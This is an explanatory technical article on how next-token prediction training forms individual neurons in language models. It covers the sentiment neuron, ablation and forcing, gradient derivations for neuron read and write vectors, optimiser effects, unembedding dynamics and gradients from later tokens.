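# How next-token prediction forms neurons: from training signal to learned behaviour

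## Neurons, features and what it means to encode a behaviour

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers train it by comparing its prediction with what actually followed, then adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to make the true continuation slightly more probable. Pre-training repeats this step over billions of words. Nobody labels which passages are German, which nouns are plural or which product reviews are angry. Yet researchers who examine trained models find single units, called neurons, whose activity closely tracks such properties. Explaining how next-word prediction can produce these neurons is a problem for interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations.

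### The sentiment neuron

The best-known early example comes from OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which in English text is roughly the next character. The network was recurrent, meaning that it carried a running state from one character to the next, and it had a single layer of 4,096 units. After a month of training, the researchers fed that state into a linear classifier to test whether it could tell positive reviews from negative ones.

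The classifier relied on surprisingly few units, and mainly on one. After the network processed an IMDB film review, this unit's value usually fell into one of two clusters, one for praise and one for complaint. A single cut-off between the clusters labelled 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The unit did more than match individual words. *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the result, describes a sentence in which the value dropped at the word "lost" and shifted further when the sentence ended, although the closing words "in the film" carry no sentiment. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at +1 or −1 during text generation, the network produced favourable or unfavourable reviews to match, though some of the unfavourable ones still contained positive sentences.

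From the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88%, Radford and colleagues inferred that almost everything the network retained about sentiment sat in that one number. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the inference by training classifiers with and without the unit on four collections of reviews. Their accuracies, in per cent:

| Input to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
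|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving the neuron out never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point, and accuracy rose slightly on the first collection. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained a thousand classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. The original inference therefore fails, because one unit can hold nearly as much information about sentiment as the whole layer while the rest of the layer holds that information too. However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs and left the language model unchanged, so their result doesn't show whether the network needs the neuron to predict bytes.

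### Tokens, loss and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, unlike the recurrent network of 2017, and they work on tokens instead of bytes. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. A space can change how a word is divided. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Harvard", which is one token after a space but splits into "Har" and "vard" without one.

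At each position in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. If it gave the actual next token probability p, the next-token loss at that position is −log p. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The only goal of training is to lower the average loss over all positions.

To predict the next token, the model keeps a vector (a list of a few hundred to tens of thousands of numbers) at each token position. The vector starts as a representation of the token itself. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer,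 the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

Two kinds of component read from the stream and add to it. Attention heads move information between positions, so the vector at a verb can receive information about a subject several words earlier. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, and their hidden units are the neurons.

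### One neuron

Write x for the residual stream at one position, as it enters the MLP layer. A neuron has a read vector r, a bias b and a write vector w. Its activation is

a = φ(r·x + b)

and it adds a·w to the stream. The dot product r·x is large when x points in a similar direction to r, so the read vector determines which texts activate the neuron. The function φ passes large positive inputs through nearly unchanged and reduces negative ones to zero or close to it. Suppose b is −1. Where r·x is 3, the activation is 2 and the stream receives 2w; where r·x is 0.4, the sum is negative and the stream receives almost nothing. The output of the layer is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons, plus a constant. (Many newer models use a gated version, in which the activation is the product of two such readings. The write side is the same.)

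An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Across all layers, this comes to about 12,000 neurons in total in a model with 70 million weights and 524,000 in one with 6.9 billion.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) examined both what activates a neuron and what it writes. The researchers sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most, and had graduate students look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. One neuron in layer 13 fired on passages that break off inside a time range, such as "from 7:00 pm Friday until". The researchers also converted each neuron's write vector into a ranking of next tokens. One neuron in layer 15 favoured "part", which was the next token in 92% of the 50 passages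 that activated it most, as in "owing in large part". Such a close match is rare. Even in the upper layers, the token that a write vector ranked first was the true continuation of the neuron's top passage for at most about 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower layers there was hardly any agreement, possibly because neurons there write information for later layers to use and do not favour particular tokens directly.

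The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so it helps to distinguish neurons from features. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as being in French or having a plural subject. It may correspond to one neuron or to a direction across many. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in a 70-million-weight model that fired on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. One reason these neurons exist is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons.

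Single neurons are still worth studying because φ acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Rotating the activations of an MLP layer does change the results of φ, so there is at least some reason to expect a feature to line up with a neuron.

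The main alternative to studying neurons is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of a very large list. These features are often easier to name than neurons, but the rewriting always loses some of the original activation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question how much the second network helps. They looked for circuits, which are sets of connected units that together carry out a behaviour. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for correct verb forms, and circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller.

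### Training runs that researchers can replay

Training sets the weights by gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The weights start at random values, and the seed is the number that determines those values and usually the order of the data.

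Studying how a neuron formed requires the model's checkpoints and the text it was trained on between them. Commercial developers rarely publish either, so most research on this question uses Pythia, a suite of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained the models on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. Half of the models trained on the full collection and half on a version without near-duplicates, and within each half every model trained on the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: one before training, ten in the first 512 steps, and one every thousand steps up to step 143,000. A released tool rebuilds the exact batch for any step.

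The Pythia suite has one seed per size, which makes it hard to tell a consistent pattern from chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, each with new initial weights and a new data order.

The checkpoints are still far apart. Each Pythia step covers 2,097,152 tokens, and neighbouring checkpoints late in training are about 1,000 steps, or two billion tokens, apart. A researcher can establish that a neuron changed between two checkpoints and can list every text the model trained on in that interval, but it is much harder to establish which of those tokens changed the neuron.

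### Three standards of evidence

People say that a neuron "encodes" French, or plural subjects, on at least three different grounds.

The weakest is selectivity, which means that the neuron's activation separates text that has the property from text that lacks it. Gurnee and colleagues searched for selective neurons with probes, small classifiers restricted to a single neuron. They found one neuron that fires on French and another that fires on the word "return" only in code written in Go. Selectivity depends heavily on the comparison text. One of their neurons scored above 0.95 out of 1 as a detector of scientific paper titles, but titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the comparison text to noticeably lower the score.

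Ablation tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the neuron, which selectivity alone doesn't show. The experimenter replaces the neuron's activation with a fixed value, usually zero or its average, and measures how much the model's performance drops. Zero is simpler, but it can put the network into a state that ordinary text never produces. A perfectly selective neuron can have little effect when ablated. Suppose a model is choosing between "is" and "are" after "The parents", and twelve neurons that fire only on plural subjects each add 0.5 to the score of "are" relative to "is". The total lead of 6 gives "are" a probability of 99.75%. Setting one of the twelve to zero reduces the lead to 5.5 and the probability to 99.59%. If a single neuron had supplied the whole lead, setting it to zero would have made the two verbs equally likely.

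Something like this may happen in real models as they grow. When Gurnee and colleagues set a French neuron to zero in the 70-million-weight Pythia model, the loss on French text rose by 8%; in the 6.9-billion-weight model, deleting one such neuron raised it by only 0.2%. Deleting a group of neurons can still do specific damage. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports ablations of the neurons that mattered most for Chinese or for English, ranked by their estimated effect on the loss, in 17 models of up to 72 billion weights. In every model, the damage fell mainly on the targeted language. Ranking neurons by how strongly they fire picks out different ones, since a neuron can be very active on a language and contribute little to predicting it.

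The remaining standard is forcing, which means setting the activation by hand and seeing whether the behaviour follows. Radford and colleagues did this with the sentiment neuron. Arora and colleagues rescaled one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by factors from 0 to 2, while the model answered questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. In a majority of their 50 questions, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. Forcing needs a control, because a large enough change to the activations in any direction will disturb a model. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies a direction in the residual stream and not a neuron, compares each change with a random one of the same size.

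A neuron can pass this last test and still fail the one before. For example, the subject of a sentence that opens with "The sheep" could be singular or plural. Forcing one of the twelve plural neurons to twelve times its usual activation would by itself give "are" a lead of 6, if nothing later in the network interfered, even though the model can do without that neuron.

### Why this feature, why this neuron, which data

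Radford and colleagues called it an open question why their network had recovered sentiment so cleanly. That question combines three separate ones, and evidence on one often leaves the others unanswered.

They suggested that learning sentiment helps with prediction, which is plausible. A reviewer who has complained for two sentences will probably go on complaining, and a network that keeps track of this can give a higher probability to the characters that come next. But tracking sentiment would help just as much if the information were spread over a thousand units.

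They suggested that a single unit took it up because the arithmetic of their recurrent network acts on each unit separately, which might favour features that sit on single units. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network and got another strongly predictive unit, but with the opposite sign. The set-up therefore seems to produce a unit of this kind regularly, though its details vary from run to run.

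Radford and colleagues observed that a network trained on novels could hardly be expected to capture the exact sentiment of a product review. This observation concerns the corpus as a whole. Identifying which of the 82 million reviews, or which characters in them, changed this unit's weights would require tracing the updates through the training run.

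## The update one token makes to one neuron

Every change pre-training makes to a neuron starts from a prediction error at some position in a text. For an MLP neuron in the last layer, the path from that error to the neuron's weights is short enough to write out in full, because what the neuron adds to the residual stream goes straight to the output. The same formulas apply to neurons in lower layers, but with a different error signal.

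### The error signal

Let h be the residual stream after the last layer. The unembedding U is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, and the logit of token v is the dot product of h with that token's row, u_v. With y as the true next token, the next-token loss is

L = −log p_y = −u_y·h + log Σ_v exp(u_v·h)

Differentiating L with respect to the logit of token v gives p_v, minus 1 if v is the true token. As a vector, this is p − e_y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and e_y has a 1 in the true token's place and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by the transpose of U carries the result back from the logits to the stream:

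g = Uᵀ(p − e_y) = Σ_v p_v u_v − u_y

This is the error signal. The loss rises fastest along g, so training moves the stream along −g, towards the true token's row and away from the average of all tokens' rows, weighted by predicted probability. Suppose the model gave the true token 20%, one wrong token 70%, and spread the remaining 10% across many others. Then −g is 0.8 times the true token's row, minus 0.7 times the wrong token's row, minus small multiples of the other rows. If the true token had 99%, no coefficient would exceed 0.01 in size, so tokens that the model already predicts well barely change any neuron.

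### The two gradients

Let z = r·x + b, so that a = φ(z). Because the neuron adds a·w to the stream, changing w by a small amount changes the stream by a times that amount. Raising the activation slightly changes the stream along w, so the loss changes at the rate w·g. The chain rule then gives

gradient for the write vector: a·g

gradient for the read vector: φ′(z)(w·g)x

Here φ′(z) is the slope of the activation function φ at z. ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its slope is 1 when the neuron is active. The gradient for the bias is the gradient for the read vector without the factor x. Gradient descent multiplies each gradient by a small learning rate η and subtracts the result from the corresponding parameter.

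The write vector turns towards the true token and away from the tokens to which the model gave too much probability, and it moves further the more active the neuron was. The read vector turns towards the current input if a higher activation would have lowered the loss, and away from it if a higher activation would have raised the loss.

The update also changes the neuron's activation on other texts. On another input x′, the change in r shifts z by −ηφ′(z)(w·g)(x·x′). If an update on a German sentence raises the neuron's activation on that sentence, it also raises it on every input with a positive dot product with x. These inputs may include most German sentences if the stream already represents the language along some direction.

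An inactive ReLU neuron gets no update from the token, because a and φ′(z) are both zero. If it is inactive on all text, no token can make it active while its inputs stay the same. With smoother activation functions such as GELU, which give small negative outputs when z is slightly negative, the neuron can still get an update.

The two vectors also depend on each other to grow. If a neuron's write vector is zero, its read vector gets no gradient, and if the neuron hardly activates, its write vector gets almost none. In a simplified case, there is no bias, x and g are constant with length 1, and r along x and w along −g start at the same value. With η = 0.01, each step multiplies both values by 1.01. They take about 460 steps to grow from 0.01 to 1, and halfway through those steps they have only reached 0.1. In a real model, g shrinks as the prediction improves, which eventually ends the growth.

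### Two steps by hand

This example has a two-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of three tokens: "und", "and" and a comma. Their unembedding rows are (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). A German context puts the stream at (1, 0) and an English one puts it at (−1, 0). The stream therefore distinguishes the languages, but on its own it gives all three tokens the same probability. One ReLU neuron starts with r = (0.1, 0), w = (0, 0.2) and b = 0.5. The learning rate is 1, and b and U stay fixed.

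The German context comes first, and the true next token is "und". The activation is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so the neuron adds 0.12 to the stream's second coordinate. The model gives "und" 37.4%, "and" 29.4% and the comma 33.2%, which makes g = (0, −0.920). The write vector's second coordinate rises to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.920 = 0.752. Since w·g = −0.184, the read vector's first coordinate rises to 0.284.

The next context is English, and the true token is "and". The activation is now −0.284 + 0.5 = 0.216. The neuron still makes "und" more likely, so g = (0, 1.108). The write vector's second coordinate falls by 0.216 × 1.108, to 0.513. Since w·g = 0.833, the read vector r moves away from (−1, 0), and its first coordinate rises to 1.117.

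| | Start | After the German step | After the English step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read vector, first coordinate | 0.10 | 0.28 | 1.12 |
| Write vector, second coordinate | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Activation on the German context | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.62 |
| Activation on the English context | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Probability of "und" after German | 37.4% | 53.7% | 61.5% |
| Probability of "and" after English | 30.7% | 28.1% | 33.3% |

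After two updates, the neuron fires only on German and favours a German word. The English text contributed more to this selectivity than the German text did. Once the write vector favoured "und", firing on English increased the loss, so the read vector moved away from the English input more than four times as far as it had moved towards the German one. The English update also reversed only part of the write vector's earlier change, because the neuron was less active on the English text.

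After the second step, the English context no longer gives this neuron a gradient, so any further improvement on "and" has to come from other parts of the model. The learning rate in this example is far larger than in real training, where the same change would take many more steps. The outcome depends on the starting values, which already slightly favoured German and "und".

### Neurons below the last layer

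What a lower neuron writes reaches the output directly through the residual stream, and also indirectly, through every later component that reads it. Its error signal therefore has several parts. Passing down through one MLP layer gives

g_below = g_above + Σ_j φ′(z_j)(w_j·g_above) r_j

where j runs over the neurons of that layer. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) writes out the equivalent sum for the gated layers of newer models. Attention heads add further terms, including some that come from the loss on later tokens.

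The sum shows how a neuron can learn to write something other than a token. If more activity in later neuron j would have lowered the loss, r_j has a negative coefficient in g_below, so subtracting g_below moves the lower neuron's write vector towards r_j, the later neuron's read vector. Over many tokens, such updates could explain why Geva and colleagues found so little agreement between write vectors and next tokens in lower layers. The term g_above still passes down unchanged, so part of the output's error signal reaches every layer.

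### Imprint and shift

According to the formulas, one backward pass should leave a trace resembling the current input on the read vectors and one resembling the true token on the write vectors. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues looked for these traces in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B in *Backward Lens* (2024). They studied model editing, in which a researcher changes one association in a trained model. They took 100 prompts with new target answers from CounterFact, a dataset of facts paired with replacements, and ran one backward pass per prompt, using plain gradient descent and no batching.

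In one example, Katz and colleagues edit GPT-2 medium, which has about 330 million weights, to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". Each MLP matrix in that model contains 4,096 neurons, so there are too many gradients to read one by one. However, each gradient is a weighted sum of a few vectors, one for each token in the prompt. These vectors are the layer's inputs for the read vectors and the error signals for the write vectors. Katz and colleagues confirmed the count by measuring the rank of the read-side gradient matrices, which is the number of independent vectors needed to build them. Outside the last layer, the rank equalled the number of tokens in the prompt in more than 98.5% of cases.

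Katz and colleagues then projected these vectors into the vocabulary with the logit lens, which passes an intermediate vector through the model's final normalisation and unembedding and ranks the resulting tokens. In layer 14, "Team" and "team" ranked highest for the input at the word "for". "Paris" ranked lowest for the error signal at the same position, as the formula predicts, because training subtracts the error signal. They call the combined change "imprint and shift" because the update adds or subtracts a copy of the input on the read side and shifts the output towards the target on the write side.

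Some neurons had slightly negative activations, and their write vectors moved away from "Paris". This still raised the prediction for "Paris", because multiplying a vector that points away from "Paris" by a negative activation gives one that points towards it.

Most positions in a prompt contributed almost nothing to the update. In GPT-2 XL, the largest write-side error signals occurred in the earliest layers at the tokens naming the subject, and around the second quarter of the layers at the prompt's last token. The projections were harder to interpret in the lowest layers, where the logit lens is less reliable.

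Katz and colleagues also tested whether the shift alone could change an answer. They skipped the backward pass and added the target token's unembedding row to one layer's write vectors, scaled by each neuron's activation. On 1,000 CounterFact samples, this changed the answer to the edited prompt about as reliably as established editing methods did, though it generalised less well to paraphrases than one of them, ROME. The test supports the write formula as a description of how an answer can change, but copying a target into the output is easier than building a neuron that fires on all German text.

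Pre-training differs from this setting in important ways. Each Pythia training step averages the gradients from about two million tokens, so no single input or target dominates. The embeddings also change along with the neurons. The analysis omits layer normalisation, and the experiments do not use Adam, the commonly used optimiser.

### Gated neurons

Among gated neurons, SwiGLU is a prevalent choice in recent language models, according to *PowLU* (2026). One of its two read vectors serves as a gate and the other as a value. Its activation is

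a = s(r_g·x)(r_v·x), where s(z) = z·sigmoid(z)

The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1, so s(z) is close to z for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. The gradients are

write vector: a·g

value vector: s(r_g·x)(w·g)x

gate vector: s′(r_g·x)(r_v·x)(w·g)x

These formulas agree with the layer-wide derivatives in *Spike No More* (2023), a paper on unstable pre-training. Both read vectors still move along the current input, but the update to each of the neuron's three vectors now depends on the other two. The value vector hardly moves when the gate is nearly closed, and the gate vector hardly moves when the value is near zero.

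The value can also be strongly negative, so one gated neuron can add w in some contexts and subtract it in others. When the value is negative, the rule for the gate reverses, and the gate vector turns towards the input if subtracting more of w would have lowered the loss. If the two read vectors come to point the same way, the activation grows roughly with the square of the input. A reading of 10 on both gives an activation of about 100, and 20 on both gives about 400. *PowLU* links this growth to the outliers that make pre-training unstable.

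### Normalisation, Adam and weight decay

Real training changes the raw gradient in several ways before it reaches the weights.

Layer normalisation rescales the stream before each MLP layer reads it. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The x in the read-vector formula is this normalised vector, so inputs from all positions have similar lengths. A final normalisation between the stream and the unembedding makes the length of h irrelevant to the prediction. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) explains that when a weight vector's length doesn't affect the loss, the gradient is perpendicular to the vector and its size is inversely proportional to the vector's length. By the same reasoning, the error signal has no component along h, and doubling the length of h halves the error signal.

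Adam rescales each weight's gradient by its own recent history. For a weight θ with gradient G, the version called AdamW computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)G

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)G²

θ ← θ − η(m̂/(√ŝ + ε) + λθ)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, s is a running average of its square, and the hats mark a correction for starting both at zero. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of the weight decay.

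At Adam's first step, m̂/√ŝ is +1 or −1, so every weight with a non-negligible gradient moves by η. In the German step above, the write vector's gradient was three times the read vector's, so plain gradient descent moved it three times as far. Adam would have moved both equally. Adam also rescales each coordinate of a read vector separately, so the update is no longer an exact copy of the input. Katz and colleagues note that Adam changes only the resulting gradient matrices, not the error signals.

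A neuron's weights still change at a step where it gets no gradient, because Adam's running average of gradients, m, retains earlier ones. With β₁ at 0.9, a gradient's contribution to m halves about every seven steps.

Weight decay, the term λθ, removes a fixed fraction of the weight at every step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that fraction is 0.01%, so a weight with no gradient would halve in about 6,900 steps. A read vector therefore keeps its length only while new gradients replace what decay removes. Kosson and colleagues calculated where the two effects balance when noise dominates the gradients and the vector's length doesn't affect the loss. Under AdamW, the vector settles at a stable length and then turns by an average of √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) radians per step, whatever the size of the gradients. With the values above, that is about 0.19 degrees. Their experiments on real networks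 agreed well with such predictions, but the assumption about length holds only loosely for an MLP neuron in a transformer.

Training also depends on how a neuron's strength is divided between its two vectors. Doubling a ReLU neuron's read vector and bias and halving its write vector leaves its output unchanged. By the formulas above, this rescaling halves the gradient for the read vector and doubles the gradient for the write vector. Under plain gradient descent, the read vector then moves a quarter as fast as before relative to its length, and the write vector moves four times as fast. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that Adam doesn't remove the mismatch. Adam gives the original and rescaled neurons the same numerical update, which is too small for the doubled read vector and too large for the halved write vector.

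The symmetry is exact for ReLU neurons and for the value path of SwiGLU, but not for GELU. At a checkpoint of a model with 123.8 million weights, Kim rescaled such pairs, including pairs in the attention layers, and then resumed training. The validation loss barely changed at the restart, but the final perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 3.78 points worse. Two neurons that do the same thing at one checkpoint can therefore learn differently from the same text.

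### The unembedding changes too

Each token's loss also updates the unembedding. The gradient for token v's row is p_v·h, minus h if v is the true token, so the true token's row moves towards the stream h and the other rows move away from it. When a neuron is active, the stream contains a·w, its activation times its write vector. The true token's row therefore moves towards w, while w moves towards that row.

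Because g passes through U, moving a write vector along −g raises the logit of the true token and also of every token whose row in U points in a similar direction. Katz and colleagues saw this when they edited a model to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", and "Macron" appeared among the affected tokens in some of the projected error signals.

Passing the error at the logits back through U also discards most of it. A vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens, while the stream has a few thousand dimensions. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured this in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 and found that 95–99% of the length of p − e_y fell outside the directions that can reach the stream. They consider this a serious obstacle to training. As evidence, they trained models of about two billion weights with the same transformer but output layers of different ranks.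 The highest-rank model matched the lowest-rank model's final loss with a sixteenth of the tokens.

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, points out that lowering the rank also restricts what the model can predict. In a model with 2.26 million weights, halving the rank of only the backward signal raised the validation loss by 0.06, while halving the rank of the whole output layer raised it by 0.18. The discarded part still trains the unembedding, and removing it from that update in an even smaller model raised the loss from 2.26 to 2.89. Murugan's models are tiny, so the size of these effects may not carry over. The discarded part makes no immediate difference to a single neuron, though, because it consists of changes to the logits that no change in the stream could have produced with the current U.

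For neurons, it matters more when U acquires its structure. At the start of training, its rows are random and nearly perpendicular to one another, so an update for "dog" has little effect on "horse". *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked every row of the unembedding across 32 checkpoints in each of four models. It combined six measures of change, such as how far the main directions in U rotate, and looked for a period when the measures peaked together.

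| Model | Period of greatest reorganisation | Share of training | Probability of so strong a peak by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M and 1B | steps 512 to 1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.005 |
| Pythia 6.9B | steps 512 to 1,600 | 0.4–1.1% | 0.04 |
| OLMo-2-7B | steps 9,000 to 28,000 | 1–3% of the main training stage | 0.12 |

For Pythia, the period runs from roughly 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens of text. The OLMo-2 result is in the same direction but could be due to chance.

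Meanings appear in the rows at about the same time. He and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows of Pythia 160M. Median accuracy rose from 50% at the start of training to 87% at the end, and all 35 categories were recognisable by step 1,000. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) compared the embeddings of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B across training and found that frequent words and function words such as "the" and "of" reached their final vectors sooner, while rarer words kept some trace of their random starting values.

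Together with the formula for g, these results suggest that updates from the first few hundred steps carry over less from one word to related words than later updates do. They also suggest that write vectors formed in that period have to follow the rows as the rows move. Neither study measured the error signals, so both points are inferences.

The stream can also carry information before the unembedding uses it. At training step 512 of Pythia 6.9B, a classifier reading the final stream could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between verbs such as "is" and "are" was still at chance. A neuron that detects plural subjects may therefore exist before the model's verb choices reflect it.

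To test what sets the timing, He and colleagues trained models of 31 million weights that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding. The directions they tracked in U typically peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. The models' final losses differed by at most 0.06. They ran each setting only once. The unembedding also held about 42% of the weights in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia 1B, so the effect may be weaker in larger models.

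## Learning signals that arrive from other positions in the text

In the sentence "The dogs are asleep, but the keys to the cabinet are missing," the plural number of "dogs" helps a model immediately, because the next token is a verb that must agree with it. The plural number of "keys" doesn't help the model predict the next token, "to", which could follow "key" just as well. It becomes useful only at "cabinet", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are". Trained models nevertheless represent many properties of a text at positions where those properties don't help predict the next token.

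Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain this in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* by tracing where the gradient comes from. They call a feature useless at a position if an optimal predictor doesn't need it there to predict the next token. Such a feature can still form for two reasons. First, attention heads at later positions read the residual stream at earlier ones, so gradients from later losses flow back to those earlier positions. Second, the model uses the same weights at every position, so an update that helps at "dogs" also changes what the model computes at "keys".

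### Three parts of the gradient

Choose a position i and a layer, and let h be the residual stream there. Write L_j for the next-token loss at position j and ∇L_j for its gradient with respect to all the model's weights. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant during the backward pass. It leaves the predictions and losses unchanged, but no gradient passes through that quantity. With ∇L_j^stop for the gradient of L_j when there is a stop-gradient on h, the three parts are:

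direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i^stop

pre-cached = Σ_{j≠i} (∇L_j − ∇L_j^stop)

shared = Σ_j ∇L_j^stop

The first two lines together subtract ∇L_j^stop once for every position, and the third adds these terms back. The three lines therefore sum to Σ_j ∇L_j, the whole gradient, so the split is exact for any position and layer. Positions before i contribute nothing to the pre-cached part, because attention doesn't use information from later positions and h therefore can't affect their losses.

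If i is the position of "keys", the direct part comes from predicting "to". The pre-cached part comes from predicting later tokens, such as "are", using what the model computed at "keys". The shared part includes the update from "dogs" and the gradients for all weights above the chosen layer, even though those weights don't affect h.

### Blocking the signal from later tokens

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced the term "pre-caching" and considers two explanations for why the stream at one position contains information about tokens further ahead. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes features at one position because they help with predictions at later positions. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best serve the current prediction are also useful later.

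To distinguish the two, they trained models without the pre-cached gradient. In this myopic training, later positions still use the activations at earlier positions, but their losses don't send gradients back to those activations.

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which it helps to prepare for later positions. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch. The correct output is x_n if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. A two-layer model can compute sin(10x_n) at position n, where it doesn't help with the output, and add up the stored values later. Ordinary models did this, and their losses, divided by how often the switch was on, ranged from 0.003 to 0.096. The losses of myopic models, scaled the same way, ranged from 0.97 to 1.26, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

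On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 for a model that couldn't use earlier positions. The myopic model therefore kept most of the benefit of context without pre-caching, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation for models of this size.

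The gap grew with size in Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. These runs started from the published checkpoints, which had already been through ordinary training, so they measure what happens when an existing model stops receiving the pre-cached signal. The gap could be larger or smaller in models trained without that signal from the start. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a similar trend in informal experiments on models trained with and without this restriction, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. The post gives no numbers for the trend.

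### Giving later positions their own weights

Rofin and colleagues also tested untied training, in which the model uses one set of weights up to a chosen position and a second set after it. Later positions still attend to earlier ones and send gradients back to them, but updates to the second set no longer change the first. If the training is also myopic, the first set learns only from losses at its own positions.

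They compared the methods on two toy tasks, using two-layer models and ten seeds. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. In Majority, the remaining ten tokens repeat the most frequent token from the random half, with ties broken at random. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat the token that most often followed "A". Majority needs only one attention head. Conditioned Majority needs a first-layer head that marks tokens preceded by "A" and a second-layer head that collects them, much like the two steps of an induction head.

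Neither the most frequent token so far nor the mark for "A" helps to predict the next token within the random half. Accuracy on the first token after it was:

| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Untied after ten tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic and untied | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Without pre-caching, the models failed to learn the two-step solution. On the random half, Rofin and colleagues also trained linear probes, which use linear regression to predict a property from the residual stream. The probes recovered the two features least reliably from models that were both myopic and untied. Restoring either signal made the probes more reliable.

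### How much each signal contributed

Removing a signal changes the whole training run. To measure what each signal contributes to an ordinary run, Rofin and colleagues compare the feature at every step with its final form. Let d be the direction that a probe finds for the feature in the finished model, whose weights are θ*. At an earlier step with weights θ, the mismatch is

R(θ) = ½(d·h(θ) − d·h(θ*))²

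and the influence of a gradient component G is

I = ∇R·G

With plain gradient descent, the component changes the weights by −ηG, which changes the mismatch by about −ηI. A positive influence means the component moved the feature towards its final form. If the steps are small, the sum of ηI over all steps and all three components approximately equals the mismatch at the start of training.

The direction d is available only after training, so the method needs two runs. The first produces θ* and the probes. The second repeats the first with the same initial weights and data order, and computes the influences as it trains. Saving every gradient component from the first run would avoid the second but take an enormous amount of disk space.

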